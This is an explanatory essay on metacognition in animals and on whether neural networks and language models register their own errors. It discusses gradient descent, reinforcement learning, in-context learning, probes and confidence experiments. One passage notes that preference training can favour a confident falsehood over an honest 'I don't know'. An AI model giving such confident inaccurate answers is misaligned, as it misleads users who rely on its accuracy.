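The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that none of these results shows an animal or infant thinking about its own mind. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, distinguish a process that controls or responds to another process from one that is *about* another. Attention, for example, affects what people see, but paying attention to a tree is not thinking about seeing. They call states about other mental states (metarepresentations) *higher-order* and states about the world *first-order*.

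On their account, a monkey facing a hard choice imagines giving each answer, expects that either may lead to a boring wait without food, and finds skipping the trial more appealing. It may have only a weak belief about the right answer and feel anxious about the result, but it need not believe anything about its belief. Hampton's monkeys could work the same way. A monkey that still remembers the picture expects to do well and takes the test, and one that has forgotten does not. The monkey needs a memory of the picture but does not need to represent itself as having one.

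This account led to a correct prediction about capuchin monkeys. In the original task, they chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and they rarely skipped hard trials. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins might simply mind risk less than rhesus monkeys do. When experimenters later offered six possible answers, cutting the chance of a lucky guess to about 17 per cent, the capuchins began to skip difficult trials.

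Carruthers and Williams explain infants' surprise in terms of curiosity. When an infant sees a ball pass through a wall, her curiosity is directed at a question, such as how that happened, and leads her to explore the ball. She need not think that she doesn't know the answer. Similarly, a monkey that looks for food before choosing between two tubes may be asking where the food is, without thinking about its own ignorance.

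Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment on autistic and non-autistic adults by Toby Nicholson and colleagues. The participants did a task like the monkeys' and another in which they reported how confident they were. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. The autistic participants did as well as the others on the monkeys' task but less well at reporting their confidence. Carruthers and Williams conclude that people judge their own confidence partly with the ability they use to understand other people's minds, and that the monkeys' task does not require this ability.

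That seems right, but the monkeys' task might still involve some other kind of self-monitoring. Carruthers and Williams accept that this is possible but see little reason to believe it. Carruthers has since allowed that an animal's curiosity may involve representing something as unknown, and that some animals may represent how much mental effort they are making. These would be modest forms of metacognition, but they go further than risk and curiosity alone.

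### Proust on feelings about thinking

The French philosopher Joëlle Proust agrees that animals can pass these tests without any concept of belief, but she thinks they still monitor their own thinking, through feelings. Whether they do is the point of disagreement in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019).

A man who cannot recall an actor's name may still feel sure that he knows it. According to Proust, such feelings depend on cues he is unaware of, such as how quickly related memories come to mind. He does not have to examine what he remembers or think of it as a memory. But the feeling is conscious, so he can use it to decide whether to keep trying. Proust calls this *procedural metacognition* and thinks that animals and infants have it too.

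Some evidence suggests that confidence depends on more than the information behind a choice. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, reports that monkeys were more confident about high-contrast pictures than about fainter ones, although contrast did not affect their accuracy. Giving monkeys a second, simultaneous task also impaired their confidence judgements more than the choices those judgements were about. Both results fit Proust's account. Carruthers could reply that high contrast usually makes things easier to identify, so a monkey might reasonably expect to do better with such pictures.

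Proust also describes an experiment in which monkeys collected tokens and lost them all if they made a mistake. Before answering, they could cash in their tokens if they accepted a delay, but they still had to answer. They cashed in much more often when they were uncertain. Proust takes this as evidence that they combined a feeling of uncertainty with what they stood to lose. But one would also expect this if they were assessing risk.

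Carruthers objects that procedural metacognition would be everywhere. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain predicts where her arm will go and corrects the movement, yet nobody calls this thinking about thinking. Proust answers that metacognition serves activities that aim at information, such as remembering or searching, and produces feelings the whole animal can act on. This excludes the arm's corrections, but it is hard to tell whether a waiting rat has a feeling or only a signal that affects how long it waits. Proust suspects that a fully developed account of curiosity might be close to her own.

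### Shea on prediction errors

The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks that metarepresentation may be much more common than either of them supposes. His example is the *reward prediction error*, a signal that midbrain neurons appear to carry by releasing dopamine. Like the prediction error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, it is the reward the animal received minus the reward it expected. If a rat expects a reward of 0.8 and receives 0.5, the signal is −0.3, and the rat lowers its estimate.

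The signal is also −0.3 if the rat expects 0.3 and receives nothing. The rewards differ in the two cases, but in both the rat's estimate was 0.3 higher than the reward. Shea (2012) argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that such signals are about the animal's own representations. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* explains that, on this view, the signal indicates that the animal's estimate of the reward was inaccurate. If Shea is right, a great many animals have metarepresentations, since humans, other primates, rodents and perhaps insects have such signals.

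This is a serious challenge to the idea that metarepresentation needs language. But a prediction error can occur even when the estimate is correct. Suppose that a lever gives a pellet on 80 per cent of presses and the rat's estimate is 0.8, the most accurate estimate possible. The signal is still +0.2 after every press that gives a pellet and −0.8 after every press that doesn't. If these signals represent the estimate as inaccurate, they are all false.

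Shea could accept this, since a signal that is often false can still be useful, like the rabbit's alarm. Or he could say that the signal represents only how far the estimate differed from this particular reward. In that case, the rat does not represent any judgement of its own as mistaken. So even if Shea is right that the signal is a metarepresentation, it may not amount to recognising an error.

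### Experiments that could tell these accounts apart

Carruthers and Williams propose an experiment on people. One group would look for information while reporting their confidence about something else, and another would look for information while doing a different task of equal difficulty. If looking for information requires people to think about their own knowledge, the first group should find the search harder. Carruthers and Williams predict no difference. That result would count against the view that people seek information by thinking explicitly about what they know, but not against Proust, who does not claim that feelings use the same abilities as explicit reports.

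A different experiment could separate confidence from expected reward. After a rat has chosen, a sound could signal that food will come on this trial whether or not the choice was correct, so the rat would have no reason to be anxious about the outcome. If its confidence neurons still responded differently to right and wrong choices, they would be tracking something other than the likely reward. That would be a problem for an explanation based only on risk, but Carruthers could point out that the neurons might still be tracking how strong the rat's belief about the odour was.

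To test whether an animal can recognise an error, experimenters need a case in which it chose confidently. Suppose a monkey has learned that green boxes contain food and blue ones do not. Under an orange lamp that makes blue look green, it confidently chooses a blue box, which stays shut. Later, somewhere else, it sees its familiar blue bowl turn green when somebody switches on the same kind of lamp. It can then swap its box for a small piece of food.

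If the monkey swaps, it cannot be acting on doubt it felt when it chose, or on bad experiences with boxes under that lamp, because it has had none. A sceptic could say that it has only worked out that the box may be blue, but this would require it to distinguish how the box looked from how it is, much as the witness did when she thought about the street lamp. That is close to what Davidson meant by the concept of error. Experimenters would also need a control group that saw the lamp leave the bowl's colour unchanged, in case monkeys swap simply because they are tired of waiting for a box to open.

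### One divide or several

If there were a single divide between creatures that recognise error and creatures that do not, one might expect these abilities to appear together. They often come apart. Hampton finds fairly strong evidence of metacognition in rats and rhesus monkeys but weaker evidence in capuchins, pigeons and dogs, so the pattern does not simply follow how closely a species is related to us. (Some of these differences may reflect how suitable the tests were for each species.)

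The abilities do not always go together in children either. In one study that Proust describes, children aged about three and a half learned pairs of pictures and then rated their confidence on a scale of smiling and frowning faces. When they were right, their ratings were no higher, but they looked longer at the confident faces. In another study, three-year-olds sensibly skipped hard questions, and their skill at this was unrelated to their scores on false-belief tests. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* finds that children of this age can report on their own knowledge if the experimenter asks in a suitable way, so some earlier failures may have been due to how the questions were asked.

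These experiments don't rule out a sharp distinction between confidence and the thought that one was wrong. But they make it harder to hold that everything short of that thought is mere conditioning, since how long a rat waits depends on whether it chose correctly and not only on what has brought rewards before.

The experiments also provide little support for Davidson's claim about belief. Carruthers, the most sceptical about animals' knowledge of their own minds, explains the monkeys' choices by their weak or strong beliefs about what is on the screen. If he is right, monkeys can have beliefs without the concept of belief. If Proust is right instead, a monkey's feeling of uncertainty still has to concern something it has perceived, remembered or judged. Both assume that the animal already takes the world to be a certain way, and they disagree only about what else it can do.

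## Whether training a neural network is selection or learning

Suppose a very small neural network filters a man's email. Its two inputs count how often the words "winner" and "free" occur in a message, and its two weights start at 0.5 and 0.1. The network multiplies each count by its weight and adds the results. A message that contains "winner" once and "free" twice scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. The message is spam, and the target for spam is 1, so the score is 0.3 too low.

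Engineers usually reduce such errors by *gradient descent*. For each weight, a training program calculates whether raising or lowering it would shrink the error, and how steeply, then moves it a little in that direction. Here each weight changes by the error times its word's count times a learning rate, say 0.1. The weight for "winner" rises by 0.03, and the weight for "free" by 0.06 because the word occurred twice. The same message would now score 0.53 × 1 + 0.16 × 2 = 0.85.

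Large networks have many layers and sometimes billions of weights, so the program has to trace the error back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it. Otherwise the step is the same. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe training as repeating this step over millions or billions of examples.

If each input is 1 when a signal is present and 0 when it is absent, the calculation for the email filter is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The weights are the associative strengths and the target is λ. Like Kamin's rats, a network that had already learned to predict a shock from a noise would learn almost nothing about a light that came on with the noise. So in the simplest case gradient descent is a model of conditioning. In larger networks it also changes how the network groups its inputs, which the Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot do.

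### Who calculates the error

Selection can only keep variants that already exist in a population. Gradient descent needs only one network, and regularly reaches combinations of weights that have never been tried. The training program never tested a filter with a higher weight for "free" against one with a lower weight, because it could calculate which change would help. Engineers can also train networks by selection, making many copies with random changes and keeping the best, but this is usually much less efficient. Conditioning only sometimes depends on trying things out. A rat has to press a lever before food can strengthen the pressing, but it can learn that a tone comes before a shock without trying anything.

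Selection also leaves each individual as it was, whereas conditioning and gradient descent change the individual. Butlin still finds the analogy with selection useful, because a network's weights correspond to the traits in a population, and feedback from the environment determines which of them last. Either process can therefore give a feature a function, since the feature is there because of its effects. This seems right about functions, but the idea of lasting fits selection better than gradient descent, which adjusts nearly every weight at nearly every step, including those that were already helping.

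What calculates the error matters more for the question of belief. In natural selection, nothing does. In conditioning, the animal's brain appears to calculate it, and the error signal can affect more than the strength of one response. For example, unexpected food can make a rat's habitual lever press goal-directed again. In gradient descent, the training program holds the target, compares the network's output with it and changes the weights. The network receives no information about the error that it could use in producing its next output.

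A hypothetical pupil sits a test every day and never sees her marks. Each night a surgeon compares her answers with the correct ones and adjusts her brain so that she will do slightly better. Her answers would improve for years without any sign to her that she had ever been wrong. In terms of the four relations to error, the surgeon corrects her errors without her registering them.

This comparison may be unfair to the network. A rat's learning mechanism is part of the rat, so perhaps we should compare the rat with the network and its training program together. That larger system registers its errors, but engineers usually detach the training program before anyone uses the network, which leaves the network without the part that registered them.

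### AlexNet and its pandas

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. During training, it received a photograph and gave each category a probability. The training program compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the network's weights by gradient descent. Butlin argues that the trained network meets Dretske's conditions for action governed by thought. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas. The network learned to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs, and it learned this partly because of the correlation. If the pattern had occurred just as often with pictures of buses, it would not have kept its connection to that answer.

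If learning turns a signal into a belief, as Dretske claimed, then AlexNet believes there is a panda in front of it when shown a picture of one, and labelling the picture is an action. Butlin thinks AlexNet is clearly not an agent and concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet's answer does not affect which picture comes next, so it cannot give a particular answer in order to influence what follows.

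In *reinforcement learning*, by contrast, a system receives a reward, which is just a number, and its output affects its next input. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games at a human level, with the score as its reward. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it changes the estimate in proportion to the *temporal-difference error*:

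R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that picking up a key in a game scores nothing but lets the player open a door, which scores a point. The system's estimate is 0.5 for picking up the key and 1 for opening the door, and γ is 0.9. When it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. The error is positive, although the system has scored nothing yet, because its new position is better than it had estimated. If it corrects half the error each time, its estimate for the key will rise to 0.7, then 0.8, and eventually nearly 0.9. It will then choose the key over an action that scores 0.3 at once and leads nowhere. Butlin calls such behaviour *instrumental* and holds that a system is an agent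 only if its learning is sensitive to later results in this way.

Nobody has to tell the system what picking up the key was worth. Only the reward comes from outside, and the rest of the error signal is the difference between two of the system's own estimates. This is closer to how an animal registers an error than anything in AlexNet's training. Because the error signal depends on the system's estimates, it can also be wrong. If the door turns out to be jammed, the system was wrong to raise its estimate for the key.

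Engineers could record what DQN does in every situation and use the records as labels to train a second network to do the same. The two would play identically, but Butlin's view implies that only the first is an agent, because only its training was sensitive to later results. Schwitzgebel would presumably treat the two alike, since he thinks present dispositions are what count.

It is also doubtful that a believer has to be an agent. If Strawson's Weather Watchers are possible, a creature could have beliefs without ever acting. AlexNet's more serious shortcoming is that its panda pattern leads only to a label. It cannot combine the pattern with other states to infer that there may be bamboo nearby.

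### Dretske on artificial intelligence

On the view he held in 1993, Dretske would not have called AlexNet a believer either. In *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), he argued that intelligence cannot be artificial. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, quotes his main requirement: "The thinking must – sometimes at least – explain the doing." On Dretske's theory, thinking can explain what a system does only if the system has learned. An artificial system has the states its makers gave it, so their reasons, rather than its own thoughts, explain what it does.

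The obvious reply is that networks learn. Butlin finds it surprising that Dretske overlooked this, since Dretske had mentioned learning in networks in a book five years earlier. Dretske seems to conflate two senses of "artificial". A thing may be artificial because people made it or because they decided how it would respond to its surroundings. Nobody decided what AlexNet's panda pattern would be, and AlexNet's designers could not have written down the weights that produce it. Similarly, a guide dog learns the way to the station even though people bred and trained it.

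Grzankowski makes the same point by contrasting a neural network with an ordinary computer instruction. A string of eight bits may mean "load address 3 into register 6", but only because engineers designed the machine to treat it that way. In a network that changes its own connections through learning, a state could come to have a role because of what it stands for, without an engineer assigning its meaning. Grzankowski thinks researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether this has happened, and that there is some reason to believe they have already found the beginnings of it.

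*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply from the same year, raised a different objection to Dretske by distinguishing acquiring a new state from having a state that later acquires content. Suppose engineers build a robot with a state that already occurs in front of ripe tomatoes and makes its arm reach out. On Dretske's theory, the state represents nothing when the robot leaves the factory. But it could come to represent ripe tomatoes after the robot had picked some and its success had kept the connection in place. The engineers could even predict what the state would come to represent.

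Dretske could answer that the wiring made the robot pick its first tomato, whatever the state indicated. That is true, but if the robot would have dropped the connection had the fruit turned out unripe, then what the state indicates helps explain why the robot is still picking tomatoes a month later.

Copying is now the usual way to pre-load a machine. A company may train one network and put its weights on a million phones. The copy on each phone has not learned anything, so on a strict reading of Dretske it has no beliefs, even if the original had some. But unlike the duplicate in the swamp, the copy has its weights because of what the original's states indicated during training. It also differs somewhat from the scarlet gilia, whose behaviour Dretske thought selection could not explain, because training does explain why each weight has its value, and copying passes that value on. So anyone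 who accepts that learning gave the original's states their content has little reason to deny that the copies' states have content too.

### The vending machine in Panama

Even if training gives a network's states content, it is not obvious whose standard determines whether one of them is an error. Dennett discussed this question using the example of a vending machine that accepts American quarters. When it accepts a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight, it has made a mistake, but only because the people who built and own it wanted it to detect quarters.

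Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as American quarters, so the machine cannot tell the two apart and responds to both by going into the same state and accepting the coin. Dennett thought that if a Panamanian drinks firm had chosen the machine to detect quarter-balboas, it would be right to accept them from the first day, and accepting an American quarter would now be the mistake. If the machine had arrived by accident, its first acceptance would mean nothing until someone found a use for the machine. Nothing inside the machine need have changed in either case.

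Fodor and Dretske could accept all this about vending machines, because they thought such a machine has only the meanings people give it, whereas a person's thoughts have meanings of their own. Dennett rejected this contrast. He imagined someone who wants to hibernate in a capsule until 2401 and builds a robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans for centuries, yet all its purposes derive from the sleeper's. Dennett thought people are in a similar position, since natural selection in effect designed them to preserve their genes.

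A trained network falls between the vending machine and the person. Suppose a network learned to recognise quarters from labelled photographs, none of which showed a balboa, and now labels a balboa "quarter". Its training does not determine whether it has made a mistake or has correctly detected "a quarter or a balboa". The people who labelled the photographs would call it a mistake, but then their intention sets the standard, as the teacher's did in Fodor's objection to Dretske. A Panamanian firm could also replace that standard with its own by training the network further on new labels.

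If a bird that pecks at red pellets tries a glass bead, the bead tastes of nothing, whatever anybody intended the bird to learn. But the bird did not choose to like the taste of pellets. That standard came from natural selection, much as DQN's came from engineers who made the score its reward. The origin of a standard therefore seems a poor reason for saying that the bird can be wrong and the network cannot. A better reason for treating them differently is that the bird can still change in response to its failures, while a network that is no longer in training cannot, whichever standard defines failure.

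### Predicting the next word

A language model first learns by predicting text. It gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from Millière and Buckner, the text so far is "To be or not to". If the model gives "be" a probability of 0.5, the usual measure of error is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.11. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answer.

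This resembles the network in Buckner's theory of forward-looking content, which learns from mismatches between what it predicted and what came next. But the training program still makes the comparison, and it compares the prediction with what somebody wrote, which may be false. In a book from 1750, the words "The whale is the largest" may well be followed by "fish". A model that gave most of its probability to "mammal" would have a larger error than one that favoured "fish", and the training program would adjust its weights to make "fish" more likely.

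Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could find out whether a model's mistake comes from a state that misrepresents something. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Researchers train a *probe*, a simple program that reads from the model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe reads "plural", they can push the activity towards "singular" without changing anything else. If the model then changes its answer to "is", the wrong verb probably came from a state that misrepresented "key" as plural. The model would then have been in error, even if nothing in it responded to the failure.

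That error concerns grammar, and predicting text may not give a model's states the function of representing anything outside language. Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo have argued that later training can. Once the model has been trained to predict text, people rank its answers, and developers adjust the weights to favour the kind people prefer. On their account, since people prefer accurate answers, this training selects states partly for their contribution to accuracy. That is plausible, but people sometimes prefer a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know", and the training program then favours the falsehood in the same way.

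Butlin argued in 2022 that a model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its outputs during training do not affect its later inputs. AI companies now also use reinforcement learning to train models on very large numbers of tasks whose results a program can check, as *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes. By Butlin's standard, a model with such training can act for the sake of later results. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that a system that uses a model of its environment to look ahead may even act for reasons.

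### Fixed weights and instinct

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights when they release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that the weights stay the same even when a user tells a chatbot that it did a good job. Every copy therefore starts each conversation with the same dispositions, and its successes and failures do not change them. In these respects a released model's dispositions are like instincts, such as the one that makes every greylag goose roll her eggs in the same way.

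A trained network's dispositions differ from instincts in their origin, because gradient descent changed a single network step by step and did not choose among many. Butlin concludes that a reinforcement learner is still an agent after engineers have frozen it, because learning still explains what it does. Beliefs also seem able to persist after learning stops. A woman with severe amnesia may be unable to learn anything new and still believe that Paris is the capital of France.

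A released model can also adapt to what it reads, which is called *in-context learning*. Given a prompt containing "pin → nip", "stop → pots" and "lamp →", a capable model will answer "pmal", although nobody has told it to reverse the letters and its weights have not changed. *When Context Sticks* (2026) calls training the outer loop and in-context learning the inner loop. The outer loop can be compared with evolution and the inner loop with learning within a lifetime, though the lifetime is very short. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) calls in-context learning "ephemeral and memoryless". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can use what it picked up yesterday only if a person or program puts it into today's prompt.

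### Is in-context learning really learning?

According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), in-context learning can be viewed as activating knowledge the model already has. On this view, the examples only determine which of its abilities the model uses. But some animal learning could work the same way. Selection supplies a gosling's readiness to follow something, but the gosling still learns whom to follow.

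Experiments by Niu and colleagues in *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) suggest that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to running an independent symbolic algorithm. De Wynter, also drawing on experiments, argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2026) that it is learning in the mathematical sense, although the model relies on its prior knowledge and the examples in the prompt and does not explicitly store what it has observed.

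*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the process as Bayesian updating. In the example above, "pin → nip" fits two rules, reversing the word and swapping its first and last letters. "Stop → pots" fits only reversal, so a model that initially treated the rules as equally likely should now favour reversal. If models do this, they respond to evidence, which is one mark of belief. But the same arithmetic describes how one type in a population grows at the expense of another, so the "belief" in the title need not mean more than a probability.

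Reading a prompt can also have the same effect as changing the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Learning without training* for the kind of block from which language models are built. In a simplified version, with single numbers in place of long lists, one part of the model passes a number to the next, which multiplies it by a weight of 4. Without the examples in the prompt, the number is 2 and the result is 8. With them, the number is 3 and the result is 12. The model would also reach 12 without the examples if the weight were raised by 4 × (3 − 2) / 2 = 2, from 4 to 6, since 6 × 2 = 12.

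The actual weight remains 4 throughout. Dherin and colleagues say the equivalent computation is "never performed on the hardware". They show that the equivalent changes have the form of gradient descent, but accept that this is partly a matter of algebra, since one can write any series of additions to the weights in that form. They also report a more striking result for a simplified model. With suitable weights, reading a set of examples gives exactly the same answer as one step of gradient descent on them.

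An equivalence of this kind does not show that the model has learned, because different changes can have the same effect. Fixed weights do not rule out learning either, because a belief can be temporary. A waiter who remembers an order for ten minutes and then forgets it completely still believes, during those ten minutes, that table six wants the soup. Whether a model's state is comparable depends on what the model can do with it while it lasts.

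In one way, in-context learning is closer than training to what the woman with the empty pocket does. Suppose a user writes, "No, the meeting is on the 14th." The model can use this along with everything else in the conversation, for example to change the date in a draft invitation and to point out that the train tickets are now for the wrong day. During training, an error changes the weights but never appears in anything the model reads. Training therefore changes a model lastingly and gives it no information about the error, whereas the user's correction gives it the information and leaves no lasting change. (Whether a model can detect a mistake that nobody has pointed out is a separate question.)

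### Models that go on learning

The weights of released models stay fixed mostly for practical reasons. Training a network on something new can make it suddenly lose much of what it could do before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. DQN, for example, lost its ability to play one game when engineers trained it on another. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) stresses a different problem. A model is tested, and perhaps formally approved, before people rely on it, and those tests apply only to the weights it had at the time. The engineer Gabe Goodhart makes the same point, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*.

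Some researchers are trying to overcome these obstacles. *Nested Learning*, a framework from Google, treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. The fastest parts deal with the immediate context, while the slowest hardly change. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines in-context learning broadly, as a model's ability to adapt to any given context. If networks of this kind become common, there may be no sharp line between training and use.

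Other work updates the weights of models that people are already using. *Position* (2026) argues that this should be normal for reinforcement learners, many of which still receive feedback after release. A coding assistant, for instance, may receive data on how often programmers accept its suggestions. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that changes a model's weights in the background as it works. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a way for models to improve from text such as error messages, since feedback in ordinary use is mostly text and standard reinforcement learning needs a number. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* raises the possibility that developers may not need to update the weights at all, because a long enough prompt could hold the six months of experience that a new employee often needs to become useful.

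A model that kept learning from its own successes and failures would no longer resemble an animal acting on instinct, but it might still not recognise its errors. If a separate program compared the model's answers with the results and adjusted its weights overnight, the model would be in the same position as the pupil who never sees her marks.

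## What language models can detect of their own mistakes

If a language model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and nobody corrects it, its internal activity may still differ in some way from when it gives a correct answer, such as that the capital of France is Paris. Perhaps only a researcher who examined that activity could find the difference. The difference might also make the model more likely to drop its answer if somebody disagrees, or the model might be able to use it when a user asks how sure it is.

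In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) says that a system *contains* information about its errors if someone could in principle recover it from the system's internal states. The system *uses* the information if it affects which answers the system gives and which it keeps when challenged. The information is *available* to the system's *self-assessment* if it affects the system's judgement of whether its own answer or reasoning is right. Experiments suggest that language models can meet some of these conditions without meeting others, whereas people tend to assume that they can draw on any sensitivity they have to their own errors when they assess themselves.

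### Information that a model contains

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked four small open models questions from ten datasets and marked the answers. They then trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether it had answered correctly. They scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.85 means that, given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the probe rates the right one higher 85 per cent of the time.

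On trivia questions, the probe for Mistral-7b-Instruct scored 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true gave a score of 0.74 at best. The gap was wider in mathematics, where the probe scored 0.92 and the model's own assessments scored 0.60. On questions about which person a pronoun refers to, the probe scored 0.92, and the model's own assessments were slightly worse than guessing.

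The probes worked best on the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. But a probe could predict errors fairly well even at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so it was probably detecting in part whether the model could answer the question at all. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, likewise find two sources of information about errors, one in how the answer depends on the question and one in the answer alone.

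Orgad and colleagues also had the models answer each question 30 times and let the probe choose among the answers. On some questions, Mistral-7b-Instruct usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. In some groups of such questions, letting the probe choose raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points, so the model's internal activity favoured the right answer even though the model usually gave a wrong one.

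None of this shows that the model registers its errors, because the probe may detect a difference that nothing in the model responds to. Similarly, a blood test can show that a man is short of iron even if he has no idea, and the doctor can read the result only because other people have worked out what it means. The researchers likewise had to supply the right answers to train the probe.

It is also doubtful that the probes detect falsehood itself. When a probe trained on one kind of question was tested on another, it usually did no better than a much simpler method that uses only the probability the model gave its answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that the internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something. When a model has nothing to recall but answers anyway, its activity looks unusual, and error detectors score between 0.86 and 0.93.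 But a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may be recalling a strong association, much as it does when it names Paris as France's. For errors of this sort in Llama models, the scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.69. So the detectors may be responding to something like unfamiliarity, which often accompanies error but is missing from the most confident mistakes.

### Confidence that changes what a model does

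A simple measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer, which researchers usually rescale to match how often such answers are right. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether this confidence affects when a model changes its answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then gave it either no advice or the answer of a fictional second model, along with that model's stated accuracy. The second model's answer either matched Gemma's or was the opposite one. The researchers sometimes hid Gemma's first answer from it by replacing it with "xx".

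The less confident Gemma had been in its first answer, the more often it changed that answer. When the advice was contrary and the first answer was hidden, Gemma nearly always switched below a certain level of confidence and seldom did above it.

The confidence Gemma needed to keep its answer was much too high. Suppose that someone is 80 per cent sure of her answer to a two-way question, and an adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is right falls to 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 0.73, so she should keep her answer. She should switch only if she was less than 60 per cent sure before the advice. With the same adviser, Gemma tended to switch unless its confidence was above 92 per cent. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than chance, Gemma tended to switch unless its confidence was above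 77 per cent.

Gemma therefore uses its confidence, although badly. But when it switched answers in this part of the experiment, it was not recognising a mistake. The experimenters had removed its first answer from the text it was given, and a model has no other record of its earlier answers. Gemma was answering the question afresh, with advice added.

When Gemma could see its first answer, its confidence in that answer rose by about 21 percentage points, and it switched much less often. It never changed its answer when the experimenters showed it that answer, offered no advice and told it that it could change, even though they had designed the questions so that it would get about a quarter of them wrong.

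A further experiment showed that Gemma did not simply copy what it saw. The model was asked which of two numbers was even, a question it could always answer correctly. The experimenters sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one and presented this as its own. Gemma then changed the answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when it saw the answer it had really given. So a model can reject a wrong answer attributed to it, at least when the question is easy. But it can do this just by working out which number is even, without thinking that it had previously got the question wrong.

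Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, let models decline questions, as Hampton let monkeys decline a memory test. OpenAI's GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7 per cent right. The experimenters then told it that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. It declined 56.6 per cent of the questions and got 69.1 per cent of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it declined far better than any other factor tested, including the questions' difficulty.

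To test whether confidence was causing the choice to answer or decline, the researchers altered it inside a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's internal activity over questions where it was confident and over questions where it was not, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added or subtracted this difference as the model worked on new questions. Gemma declined 66.5 per cent of questions when they lowered its confidence by the most they tested, and 7.0 per cent when they raised it.

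These results are stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because they show the model acting on the signal. But the signal is only a rough guide to error. Gemma's internal activity just before it answered separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.59, no better than its ordinary confidence. As with Natua and the tones, a model could have a state like this without representing its answer as an answer.

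### What a model says about its confidence

A model that rates its own answer in words has to treat that answer as something to assess. In the same experiments, the researchers showed GPT-4o, Gemma and two other models each question with the model's own answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. These ratings helped predict which questions each model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the probability it assigned to its answer. But they were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

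Kumaran (2026) offers an explanation in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told what would come next. It was later given its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". If the rating were only an estimate of the chance of being right, we would expect it to predict this choice about as well as it predicted correctness. In most cases it predicted the choice considerably better. When Kumaran removed whatever the ratings had in common with the probabilities, the remainder barely predicted whether the answer was right, but it still predicted whether the model would show it.

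The pattern also held in four *reasoning models* (models that write out their working before they answer), including Kimi K2 Think and Gemini Flash 3. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. People sometimes use "certain" this way too. A witness who says she is certain the car was blue may be telling the barrister that she will not back down. So a model that says it is unsure may be about to abandon its answer without having detected anything wrong with it.

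Even a good estimate is of little use to a model that does not act on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would cost λ points, and declining would earn nothing. If a model's confidence is c, answering is worth on average

c − (1 − c) × λ

This is positive only when c is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent confident. The threshold rises to about 91 per cent with a penalty of 10 and 99 per cent with a penalty of 100.

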